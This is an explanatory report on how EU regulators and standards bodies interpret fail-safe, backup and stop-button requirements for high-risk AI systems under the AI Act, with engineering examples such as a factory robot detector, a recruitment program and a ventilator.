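# How regulators interpret fail-safe and backup-plan requirements for AI systems

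## What it means for a system to fail safely

Fail-safe and backup-plan requirements are legal duties to prepare for when a technical system stops working as it should. The central European law on artificial intelligence is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation with detailed rules for "high-risk" AI, such as software that protects workers from machines or ranks job applicants. Article 15(4) lists "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to make such systems robust, meaning resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, but the Act does not define either kind of plan.

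Older laws impose similar duties on other industries. Product-safety law covers makers of machinery, cars and medical devices, and financial law covers banks and insurers. But these laws address different dangers. A fail-safe metal press is designed to stop when something goes wrong, while a bank's continuity plan is meant to keep payments running. Anyone interpreting the phrase in the AI Act has to work out whether the drafters meant stopping safely, continuing to operate, or both.

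### From fault to harm

Suppose a factory robot arm has no fence around it. A camera films the area, and an image-recognition program, the detector, checks every frame for people and sends the arm a stop signal when it finds one. The developers trained the detector mostly on pictures of people standing up. A technician then kneels beside the arm to pick up a bolt.

Engineers use a separate term for each step from the cause of an accident to the injury. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave the first three terms their standard definitions. The *fault* is the cause, in this case the gap in the training, which lay dormant in the program from the first day until the kneeling technician activated it. The *error* is the wrong value the program now holds internally, a low score for "person". Plenty of errors go no further,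 and here the next frame may produce a correct score in time. If it doesn't, the detector reports a clear floor when a person is there. This is the *failure*, the point at which the service delivered departs from correct service. The arm keeps moving with a person in reach, which is a *hazard*, a potential source of harm, and the *harm* is the broken wrist.

The chain repeats at every level of a system. For the robot installation as a whole, the detector's failure is only a fault, and it may not cause the installation to fail, because a pressure-sensitive mat on the floor would stop the arm anyway. Two honest engineers can therefore disagree about whether "the system failed" that afternoon if they draw the system's boundary in different places.

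Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish failures that come with a warning from failures that don't. A detector with a smashed lens can register a black image and raise an alarm, but a detector that misses a kneeling person raises no alarm because it registers no fault. An emergency plan that starts only when an alarm sounds is useless in the second case.

What counts as harm varies with the legal text. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) cites the definition in ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons". This excludes damage to property or reputation. Recital 75 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also counts effects on fundamental rights, for instance from wrong or biased outputs. A program that sorts job applications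 can therefore do harm in the Act's sense without physically injuring anyone, and it is much less obvious what "failing safely" would mean for such a program.

### Stopping and being safe

Shutting off is a safe way for some machines to fail, but not for others. When a circular saw loses power, the blade coasts to a stop and the carpenter loses a few minutes, but a patient who cannot breathe unaided may die within minutes if a hospital ventilator loses power.

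Avižienis and colleagues distinguish *fail-halt* systems from *fail-safe* systems. A system is fail-halt if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all halts. It is fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the damage is similar in size to the benefit the system provides when it works. A saw that fails only by stopping is both, while a ventilator that fails only by stopping is fail-halt but not fail-safe.

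Engineers as a whole do not share one meaning of "fail-safe" that a lawyer could apply to Article 15(4). Stolte and colleagues reviewed the literature on cars and found many papers on automated driving that use "fail-safe" or "fail-operational" without defining them. The existing definitions also differ. Some authors call a system fail-operational if it continues its normal work despite a fault, others if it keeps just enough function to reach a defined end state. Usage varies even more outside the car industry, where one pair of safety researchers uses "fail-safe" for a system designed not to fail in the first place.

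These definitions are the most useful for comparing laws. A *fail-safe* system is designed so that a failure leads to a *safe state*, in which nobody faces unacceptable risk. The system often reaches that state by stopping, and it must be able to stay there. A *fail-operational* system continues to perform its function after a failure, fully or in reduced form. Stolte and colleagues use "fail-operational" only for full performance and "fail-degraded" for reduced performance. *Degraded operation* is the reduced form, as in the limp-home mode of a car engine, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly.

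Three more terms describe the resources available if a system fails. A *backup* is a second resource ready to replace the first, such as a hand-squeezed breathing bag kept next to a hospital ventilator. Copies of data, a spare system, another supplier or a written procedure also count. A *fallback* is whatever takes over when the main system stops working. In the hospital, this is the nurse who picks up the bag. For an AI system, it might be a person, a simpler program, a fixed setting or a second system. *Redundancy* is having more than one way to do the same job, as the hospital does for getting air into a patient's lungs.

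Stolte and colleagues tie each of these labels to a specific combination of faults rather than to a system as a whole. They point to similar guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. For example, a ventilator with a battery is fail-operational in a power cut, but the battery doesn't help if a tube is blocked. A manufacturer's claim that a system is fail-safe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of failure and the situation.

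### Halting the component, halting the service

Stolte and colleagues describe a steering system with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Two electric motors, A and B, move the steering rack, and a control unit divides the required force between them. If motor A develops a fault, it fails safely because a built-in mechanism makes it go slack, so that it applies no force.

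Whether the car can still steer after motor A shuts down depends on motor B. If B alone can supply the full range of force the car needs, steering is unaffected. If B can supply only part of it, steering is degraded, which is acceptable as long as the remaining force is enough to drive safely. Without motor B, the same "safe" shutdown of motor A would leave a moving car with no steering.

In a power-steering system, the motor is a *component* and steering is the *service* it supports. In AI law, the component is the AI system, and the service is the activity that people depend on and that the system helps to deliver. The component can stop while the service continues. For example, if a program that adjusts a ventilator's pressure from breath to breath halts, the ventilator may still keep the patient breathing at a fixed setting. Similarly, a bank that switches off its fraud-detection model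 can screen payments with simple rules, or it can freeze every account until someone repairs the model. The model is off in both cases, but customers can still make payments only in the first.

The factory robot is the opposite case. Its detector exists to protect people, so the worst outcome is that the detector stops signalling while the arm keeps working. The arm has to stop because the detector has stopped, so the designer must wire it to treat silence as a stop signal. Kopetz, a specialist in real-time computing whom Stolte and colleagues cite, made the general point that a safe state is a condition of the thing under control, not of the computer that controls it.

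A regulator can require an AI system to stop and also require the service it supports to continue. These requirements conflict when the AI system is the only way to deliver the service.

### How a legal phrase becomes a test

Inspectors cannot measure "fail-safe plans" with an instrument, and several layers of text with unequal legal force lie between that phrase and an actual test.

A regulation's recitals are the numbered paragraphs of explanation that precede its binding articles. They form part of the preamble, which the European Court of Justice held in Case C-162/97 has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's actual provisions. Judges do consult recitals to find the purpose of an article whose wording is unclear. Recital 75 of the EU AI Act describes fail-safe plans as "mechanisms enabling the system to safely interrupt its operation", which sounds like stopping.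 This is good evidence of what the drafters had in mind, but it cannot by itself create a duty to install a stop mechanism or forbid a backup that keeps the system running.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, also issues guidelines. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are typical. They set out the Commission's own interpretation of certain concepts, with practical examples, to help companies and the national authorities that police the market, but a court may disagree with them. A court may also disagree with the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, which ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) describes as not legally binding but key to understanding those rules.

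The engineering detail is set at a lower level, in *harmonised standards*. The Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It asks one or more of the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If a company then follows the standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements, which is known as the *presumption of conformity*.

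Under the European Commission's 2025 request for AI standards, a system is presumed to conform only with the requirements that the cited standards, or parts of them, cover. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a note from a German body for occupational safety in standardisation, warns that even a standard cited in the Official Journal may not cover every necessary aspect.

Fail-safe plans do not yet have a harmonised standard. The Commission requested AI standards in May 2023, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines, in April and August 2025. By the time of that update, the Official Journal listed one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management, meaning how a company that provides AI systems organises its work. The other standards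 were still in development. A company can comply without a standard, but it must then argue from the text of the law alone that its plan is good enough.

The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and gave late standards as one reason. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

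The AI Act's requirements can apply indirectly, as they do to the robot's detector. The detector is plainly a "safety component" under the amended definition, because it is intended to prevent risks to people's health and safety. But the Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Article 15(4) will apply to the robot's manufacturer in whatever form the Commission gives it there.

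This leaves a lot of power with the people who draft standards. The European Parliament resolved in 2010 that legislators should define the essential requirements and standardisers only the technical means of meeting them, a passage the European Commission reproduces in its handbook on standardisation. That division is hard to keep with a phrase as open as "fail-safe plans", because whoever writes that a system must stop within so many seconds, or must keep running on a second server, has decided what the phrase means. Access to the drafting process is therefore under debate, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request for more openness made that November.

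### Assessing a product, supervising a firm

Before a product goes on sale, its manufacturer must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that it meets the legal requirements. Depending on the product, the manufacturer does this itself or brings in a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised for the task. Some product laws let the manufacturer choose a procedure that relies on harmonised standards, and the Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this choice when the product contains a high-risk AI system. Whether anyone outside the company reviews the fail-safe plan before sale can therefore depend on whether the manufacturer uses such standards.

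The assessment covers a system's design rather than each unit sold. Under a transitional rule in the Omnibus, for example, a company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply may keep selling units of the same type and model without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. The main check comes before the sale, although providers must also monitor their systems in use and authorities can order a recall.

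The Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's 2022 law on technology risk in finance, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep continuity plans, test them and report serious incidents. Its aim is *operational resilience*, the ability to keep delivering important services through disruption. Supervisors monitor firms for as long as they are in business, rather than certifying each piece of software before sale, so they can respond to problems that arise after a system is in use. For example, a supervisor can return the following year, find that the staff who knew the manual procedure have left, and demand a remedy.

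Some systems face both kinds of scrutiny. A bank's credit-scoring model can be a high-risk system under the AI Act and part of a service that the financial supervisor wants to keep available. The assessment before sale covers how the model was built, including any means of stopping it. The supervisor is concerned with how the bank will handle loan applications after the model is stopped.

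## What the EU AI Act says about robustness and fail-safe plans

*Article 15* of the AI Act covers providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems and put them on the market. They must design each system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout its lifecycle. Under paragraph 4, a system "shall be as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside it or in its surroundings, and the provider must take "technical and organisational measures" to that end. Providers "may" achieve robustness with "technical redundancy solutions", and these "may include" backup plans or fail-safe plans. The same paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to limit the risk that biased outputs return as inputs.

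### Whether "may" leaves any duty

A provider does not break the law merely by having no fail-safe plan. Article 15(4) uses "shall" in its first and last parts, but "may", twice, in the part about plans. Redundancy is therefore one way to achieve robustness, and a backup or fail-safe plan is one form of redundancy. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, uses stronger wording, under which technical solutions "shall include, where appropriate," measures against a list of attacks. Article 15(4) does not use that wording for fail-safe plans.

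A company can breach the AI Act if its system handles failures badly. Suppose a company sells a program that sorts job applications into "invite" and "reject". A customer's scanner wears out and starts turning CVs into garbled text, and the program rejects them. The company could have added an inexpensive check that detects unreadable text and passes those applications to a recruiter. If it did nothing else about bad scans, it will struggle to show that the program was "as resilient as possible", as the first sentence of Article 15(4) requires. The lack of a fail-safe plan would be evidence of that breach.

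The company could also have trained the program on bad scans until it read them correctly. It might then need no plan for that fault. So an assessor who only asks to see a fail-safe plan will learn little. It is more useful to ask which failures the provider foresaw, what the system does in each case, and what would have been lost by stopping or switching to something else.

The sentence about redundancy covers "technical" solutions, which do not obviously include a human fallback such as a recruiter who reads CVs by hand. But the preceding sentence also requires organisational measures, so trained staff and a written procedure can count towards resilience.

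### Interruption and backup

Recital 75, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes safely interrupting a system when there are "certain anomalies" or when it operates "outside certain predetermined boundaries". The second condition is easier to inspect because someone must have set the boundaries in advance and can produce them on request. For the sorting program, they might be a list of languages and a minimum share of readable words per page. Anomalies are vaguer, and a system can react only to those it detects.

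The interruption also has to be safe. If the sorting program halts the night before a deadline and nobody reads the remaining applications, those applicants lose their chance at the job. The recital covers effects on fundamental rights as well as safety, so this interruption is hard to call safe, even though the program stopped as designed.

The recital does not mention backups, so it doesn't clarify what the word means, and different kinds of backup protect against different failures. A second server running the same program helps if the first one catches fire, but it would also reject the applicants with garbled CVs.

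The article and the recital also classify fail-safe plans differently, the article as a kind of redundancy and the recital as a technical solution for preventing or minimising harmful behaviour. A program that simply stops when it cannot read its input is not redundant, because it has no second way to do the job. Read literally, the article would cover a fail-safe plan only where something else takes over or a separate device does the stopping. The recital's broader category makes more sense, and a provider can rely on it anyway, because the duty to be resilient does not prescribe any particular means. People writing technical standards might still use the literal reading to demand a second, separate channel for every stop.

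### Stopping and consistent performance

An AI system that repeatedly interrupts itself need not breach the consistent performance requirement in Article 15(1) if it stops within its planned boundaries. Although the Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, which a halted system cannot do, Article 15(1) requires consistency only in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, not in availability.

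The EU AI Act does not define "consistent", as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in their legal analysis, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The result of an assessment could therefore depend on how the assessor measures consistency. Machine-learning researchers often track how much a measure such as accuracy varies over time, and an assessor could treat low variance as consistency.

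Suppose the sorting program handles 1,000 applications a week and gets 95% right. Then the scanner garbles 200 of them. If the program sorts everything and gets half of the garbled ones right, its accuracy falls to 86%. If it stops on the garbled ones and sorts only the other 800, its accuracy on those stays at 95%, so it looks consistent. But if the assessor counts the 200 unsorted applications as failures, its score falls to 76%, lower than if it had sorted everything. Nolte and colleagues want standards and Commission guidelines to settle how to measure consistency, a choice that will also determine, perhaps unintentionally, whether stopping helps a system meet the law's consistency requirement.

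### How strict the robustness duty is

Nolte and colleagues argue that the robustness duty in Article 15(4) covers only problems with unintended causes, because Article 15(5) deals with deliberate attacks. The drafting history partly supports this reading. In 2019, ethics guidelines from a Commission-appointed expert group included resistance to attacks under "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission's 2020 White Paper also kept attacks under robustness. The 2021 proposal for the Act was the first official document to move them to cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the final Act still describes technical robustness as including resistance to attempts to alter a system's use, which Nolte and colleagues regard as a leftover from the earlier texts.

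The division between accidental faults and deliberate attacks works reasonably well for sorting problems into legal paragraphs, but it is a poor guide for designing a fail-safe mechanism. A factory camera produces a white image whether the evening sun or a prankster's laser dazzles it. The robot arm has to stop in both cases, and the image doesn't show whether the cause was deliberate.

The Act's exact wording also weakens the claim. Nolte and colleagues quote Article 15(5) as referring to "malicious third parties", but the AI Act has "unauthorised third parties". The Act's phrase includes a curious teenager who breaks into a system without meaning harm, but arguably not an angry employee who sabotages it using a valid password. If Article 15(5) does not cover the employee's sabotage, then Article 15(4) has to, so it cannot be limited to accidents.

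They also misquote Article 15(4), giving "back-up or contingency plans" where the Act has "backup or fail-safe plans". A contingency plan is usually a plan for carrying on, so a reader who knew the sentence only from their paper would miss the reference to stopping. The error doesn't affect their argument, since they cite the sentence only to show that a system's parts should support its robustness when some of them fail.

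Their second claim is about the level of robustness. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level, while Article 15(4) requires as much resilience as possible, which sounds stricter. They treat the first as a general principle and the second as its specific meaning for robustness, so that "appropriate" means "as resilient as possible". This reconciles the two sensibly, but they then qualify it heavily. Under Article 8 the provider takes account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and under Article 9 it balances the requirements against each other and may leave an acceptable residual risk. With these allowances, "as resilient as possible" is again close to "appropriate", though a provider probably still has to justify leaving out a cheap and available safeguard.

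They also infer that the law is stricter about accidents than about attacks, because a system need only be "resilient" to attacks. They suggest this is because unintentional causes are mostly within the provider's control. Providers can control programming mistakes, but they have much less control over fog, a customer's worn-out scanner or a technician who kneels beside a robot. Article 15(4) expressly includes faults in the system's surroundings.

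The terms "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" don't settle whether a system should stop or continue. The company with the sorting program could make it stop at the first smudge, which would prevent many wrong rejections but send recruiters many legible CVs. Or it could let the program tolerate more damage, with fewer interruptions but more mistakes. Either setting could be the more resilient one, depending on whether resilience means avoiding wrong decisions or continuing to process CVs.

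The third claim is that assessors must examine each component of a system separately and combine the results into an overall one. Nolte and colleagues base this on the list in Article 15(5), which names training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model itself as possible points of attack. Article 15(4) has no such list. Component tests are useful, but they are especially weak for judging backups. The main program and its replacement may each pass every test, and the system can still fail because switching between them takes a minute too long. Nolte and colleagues do mention that technical solutions can depend on each other, and for backups an assessor mostly needs to test that dependence.

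### From "fallback plan" to "fail-safe plan"

The 2019 ethics guidelines used a different term, "fallback plan". Nolte and colleagues describe it as a switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or to a procedure that involves a human. Either way, the task can continue. The sorting program might switch to a rule that invites every applicant with the required licence, or pass the applications to a recruiter.

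The Act refers to "backup or fail-safe plans", which differs from the wording in the ethics guidelines. Lawmakers may have narrowed the idea to interrupting the system, the only part that recital 75 explains. It seems more likely that they meant to cover both stopping ("fail-safe") and continuing ("backup"). Lawyers usually assume that every word in a statute has some effect, and "backup" would add almost nothing if it only meant another way to interrupt the system. On this reading, a set of fixed rules or a person who takes over can count as a backup. However, the ethics guidelines are not law, and a court could interpret "backup" more narrowly, such as spare copies of data and software.

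### When stopping is itself a failure

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published in May 2026, explain when an AI system is a "safety component" of a product. Under the definition at the time, a system qualified if it performed a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangered health, safety or property.

The European Commission lists wrong outputs, drift, late responses and "loss of function or availability" among the possible failures. A system can therefore fail by becoming unavailable, even if it never gives a wrong answer. The failure must create a real danger, and the Commission excludes inconvenience, purely financial loss and "minor service degradation". One of its examples is a program that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the program is still a safety component if a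 malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A program that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill.

On this account, if a ventilator depends on its control program, even a clean shutdown of that program is a dangerous failure.

The draft also covers AI systems that stop or slow other systems. According to the European Commission, a camera program that detects people near a robot and triggers "a safe stop or speed reduction" performs a safety function, as does a program that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown. An AI system that supervises another system's safety function also performs one.

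If a manufacturer adds a second AI program to monitor the first and stop the machine when it behaves oddly, the monitor is a safety component too. If it also meets the other condition for high-risk status, which depends on the product's assessment procedure, the monitor must be as resilient as possible, and someone has to plan for its failure. Adding a third AI program to watch the monitor would raise the same problem. The natural solution is to use something simple instead, such as a timer that cuts the power when the monitor stops sending signals.

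The draft is limited evidence about Article 15 because it interprets the rules on classification, and "failure" may not mean the same thing in both places. The Omnibus also amended the definition of a safety component two months after the draft came out, so the Commission will have to revisit that part of the draft. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

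Guidelines on the robustness requirement itself are further off. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the general part of the same draft, says only that future guidelines will help companies comply with the requirements for high-risk systems.

### The Spanish supervisor's advice

The most concrete official advice so far comes from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, which developed a set of guides with companies in a pilot programme. Its *Robustness guideline* (2025) is not binding, but it goes further than the Act on safe interruption. Recital 75 mentions this as an example of what a provider may build, while the guideline says that where a provider cannot adequately guarantee robustness, the system "must be prepared to interrupt its operation in a controlled manner".

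It also describes a sequence. When robustness suffers, the system alerts the people responsible. If they don't respond within a time that the provider has established as safe, the system shuts itself down. The provider documents the minimum acceptable value for each measure of robustness, and when the system can no longer guarantee those values, there must be a way to notify a human operator, to interrupt the system, or both. This turns the recital's "predetermined boundaries" into figures that an inspector could look up. (Article 14 of the Act separately deals with a person's power to stop a system.)

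AESIA asks providers to back up data, models and logs automatically, and to have ways to make them fail safely and tools to recover them afterwards. It recommends keeping the copies in more than one place, ideally with a second device or secure cloud hosting. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must know the backup and fail-safe plans and monitor the backup system.

AESIA illustrates this with a program that helps police identify false crime reports. Citizens can file a report at any station at any time, so the provider runs the program in several data centres to keep the service available if one fails. This plan for continuing the service works well against a power cut. But AESIA says the especially serious error is to classify a true report as false, because the police may then not deal with it properly. Extra data centres don't protect against this error, because they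 all run the same program. The shutdown sequence is more useful here, since it stops the program and officers judge the reports themselves, although more slowly.

In another example, the system keeps running in what engineers call degraded operation, rather than stopping or switching to a backup. An employer uses a program to rank employees for promotion, but some of their records are incomplete. The program lists the affected employees so that staff can correct the records, and it can also produce an alternative ranking using estimates of the missing information. That ranking is only as fair as the estimates, which might disadvantage an employee whose record is unusual as well as incomplete, so the list for human review matters more.

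AESIA thus recommends both stopping and continuing, but it gives no rule for choosing when the two conflict. A provider has to decide based on the system's purpose and the harm each kind of failure could do. The advice may still matter outside Spain, because AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the page presenting the full set, describes the guides as a basis for the Commission's working group on the European guides.

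### Fixed dates and an unwritten standard

Under the Omnibus, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, apply from December 2027 for listed uses and from August 2028 for regulated products. These dates are sixteen and twelve months later than the original ones, according to *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a note by the law firm William Fry.

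The Commission had first proposed a more flexible start date. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules would have applied only after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, subject to maximum deadlines. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates. The duty to be as resilient as possible will therefore apply from its fixed date even if the standard explaining it is not ready.

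The transitional rule for unchanged designs could give providers a reason not to add a stop mechanism or a backup system to old products. Cuatrecasas notes that a significant design change brings the full set of obligations, including a conformity assessment. Adding either safeguard could well be a significant change.

Work on the robustness standard has effectively restarted. The Commission's request to the standards bodies lists accuracy and robustness separately, but the drafters first covered both in one document, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). National bodies collected comments on that draft, and *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), the record from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), shows that the comment period there closed on 6 January 2026. The drafters have since split the two topics. Accuracy is now Part 4, as StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows,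 and robustness is Part 5 (prEN 18229-5).

*AI trustworthiness framework*, the entry for Part 5 by the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date and lists no draft. That leaves just under sixteen months before the first group of high-risk systems has to comply. The drafters must write the text, take it through comments and approval, and have the Commission cite it in the Official Journal. They can reuse work from the combined document, so they could still finish in time, but the record on earlier deadlines for AI standards is not encouraging.

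The numbering can mislead anyone looking for the standard. AESIA's guide, written before the division, names Part 2 as the future basis for assessing robustness. The entry for that part, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), keeps the title "Accuracy and robustness" and offers a draft dated January 2027. According to its abstract, however, the document now covers transparency.

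## Stopping on command

The self-interruption that recital 75 describes works only if the system detects that something is wrong. The robot's detector missed the kneeling technician and registered no fault, but a colleague across the hall might have seen the arm moving. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, is meant to give that colleague a way to stop the robot.

Paragraph 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing a system to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system must then be able to "come to a halt in a safe state".

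### What the stop button has to do

Overseers must have this ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a particular system needs no stop button. This is easier to argue for a program that ranks job applications overnight, because a recruiter can ignore the ranking in the morning, than for one that sends rejection letters every few seconds. The provider can also specify a stopping procedure and leave the deployer to put it in place. Phoning the IT department might qualify as a procedure if someone there can respond quickly enough.

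Article 14(4)(d) covers single decisions and requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. If the program rejects one well-qualified nurse, the recruiter can override that rejection and leave the program running. But if it starts rejecting everyone whose CV has two columns, correcting each rejection is impractical, and the recruiter needs the stop button.

The Act does not define "safe state". Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the halt has to be safe for people. A ventilator's maker, for example, would need to design the stop so that the machine falls back to a fixed setting. On a narrower reading, the phrase describes only the software, and the ventilator's control program would halt safely if it closed its files and saved its data, whatever happened to the patient.

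Some systems have no safe way to halt. For these, the words "intervene in the operation" allow the provider to offer a takeover by a person instead. A provider could also misuse those words to leave out a stop that would have been easy to build. The qualification "as appropriate" helps prevent this, since an assessor can ask why a stop was inappropriate.

### When the deployer must stop using a system

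Article 14 provides for a stop button but does not require anyone to press it. That duty is in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is especially important because a night-shift operator who needs a manager's permission to stop the line can't readily use the button when the manager is away.

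Article 26(5) applies when a deployer has reason to consider that a system may present a risk, even if staff follow the instructions. The deployer doesn't need proof of harm or of a defect. It must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay", and must suspend use. "Risk" is a term from EU market surveillance law that means, roughly, a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose.

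Suppose a hospital notices that its ventilators' control program sometimes sets the pressure too high for very small patients. Article 26(5) requires the hospital to suspend the program, with no exception for patients who are on the ventilators at the time. It doesn't require the hospital to have a fallback ready. Because the article refers to suspending "the use of that system", the hospital may keep ventilating patients by other means, but it can do so only if it has arranged them beforehand.

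Banks and insurers satisfy the AI Act's duty to monitor an AI system by complying with the governance rules in financial law. This exemption mentions only monitoring, so a bank that finds that its credit-scoring model endangers applicants' rights probably still has to suspend it.

The Omnibus amended Article 2(2) of the AI Act so that the Act, including Articles 14 and 26, no longer applies directly to machinery (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The replacement rules in the Machinery Regulation must reflect a list of the Act's provisions that includes Article 14 but not Article 26. This leaves a gap, because the robot's manufacturer will have to provide a means of stopping the detector, but the factory that uses it will have no duty under this list to suspend use. Workplace safety law still requires the factory's owner to keep equipment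 safe, but it doesn't include the AI Act's duty to warn the provider.

### How quickly a person can act

A stop button is useful only if someone can decide to press it before the harm occurs. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appears to address this. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October. It sells the full draft from €105.20 and offers the contents list for free.

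In DIN's contents list, the risk management clauses begin with identifying risk scenarios, followed by "Reaction timeframe". This suggests that providers will have to work out how long a person has to respond in each scenario. Another clause is headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", and a third covers overload and conflict. If a robot arm takes half a second to reach the technician, the provider cannot rely on a colleague to press a stop button and needs an automatic stop. The colleague's role then becomes setting limits beforehand or reviewing incidents afterwards.

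The draft also has a clause for each of four kinds of intervention: disregard, override, reverse and "Safe state transition". The last takes the place of the stop button, but neither "stop" nor "halt" appears in its title. That wording would suit the ventilator, whose safe state is a fixed setting. The clause is about a page long, and the standard is "not specific to any particular sector", according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. The clause can require a provider to identify a safe state, but it can hardly specify what that state is for a ventilator or a recruitment program.

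Spain's supervisor gives firmer advice in a non-binding guide to human oversight. AESIA (2025) recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect. In one example, an insulin pump's software proposes the next dose, and a doctor checks or adjusts it before the patient takes it. Stopping the software is fairly safe here because the doctor already has the patient's blood readings and can set the dose without it. AESIA recognises that approving each action becomes impractical when a system takes thousands of actions a minute.

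AESIA calls for a mechanism for "immediate deactivation" at every level of autonomy. This is stricter than the Act, which requires a stop only where appropriate, but AESIA leaves out the safe state. It adds that the mechanism does not replace a business continuity plan, which restores the process that the system supported. The guide therefore calls for both, but in different documents. The provider describes the stop in its manuals, and the deployer writes the oversight procedures. Someone still has to check that the stop and the continuity plan are compatible, for instance that following the plan doesn't restart a program that an overseer has just stopped.

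AESIA also proposes testing the overseers. In a "forced error" mode, which should run only in a test environment, the system is made to produce wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, and the test shows whether the doctor notices. A deployer could use the same exercise to measure how long staff take to stop a system that keeps making errors, which is the figure needed for a reaction-time clause.

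### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders have long distinguished between kinds of stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories based on what happens to the machine's power.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and the machine comes to rest without control over how it slows down. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, then cuts it once the machine is still. A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on afterwards.

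Cutting the power at once is usually the safest way to stop a small drill, but some machines need power to become safe. A heavy centrifuge that uses its motor as a brake may stop in seconds with power but spin for minutes without it. Cutting power to a crane that lifts steel with an ordinary electromagnet is even worse, because the magnet drops its load.

A category 1 stop depends on the machine's controller to carry out the braking. If a faulty controller is the reason for the stop, the machine may not slow down at all. Designers can add a separate timer that cuts the power after a few seconds, whatever the controller does. Category 2 is convenient for short pauses and for holding a raised load in place, but because the power stays on, a fault could set the machine moving again. The standard therefore accepts only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

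Similarly, EU machinery law requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. A machine does not need one if a stop would not reduce the risk.

These distinctions apply well to software. Killing the recruitment program mid-batch resembles category 0 and may leave some applicants with a recorded rejection but no letter. The program could instead finish the application it is working on, pass the unread ones to a recruiter and then shut down, as in category 1. A provider that promises a "stop" should specify which it has built. AESIA's "immediate deactivation" sounds like category 0, while Article 14's "halt in a safe state" often requires category 1.

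### Kill functions in trading

Financial law has a more precise duty to stop than the AI Act, and it applies whether or not a trading program uses AI. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". An unexecuted order is an offer to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted.

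The firm must also know which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel the right orders without cancelling all of them. Its compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in constant contact with someone who does. Once a year, the firm must test whether the function works under heavy traffic, including twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. An inspector can check each of these requirements, unlike the standard "as appropriate and proportionate".

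ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, told firms in *Kill functionality* (2017) that they did not need one button for all their systems and could use a combination of switches and procedures. But a single decision by the firm should be enough to immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. ESMA also mentions "adequate and gradual procedures" to avoid disrupting the market.

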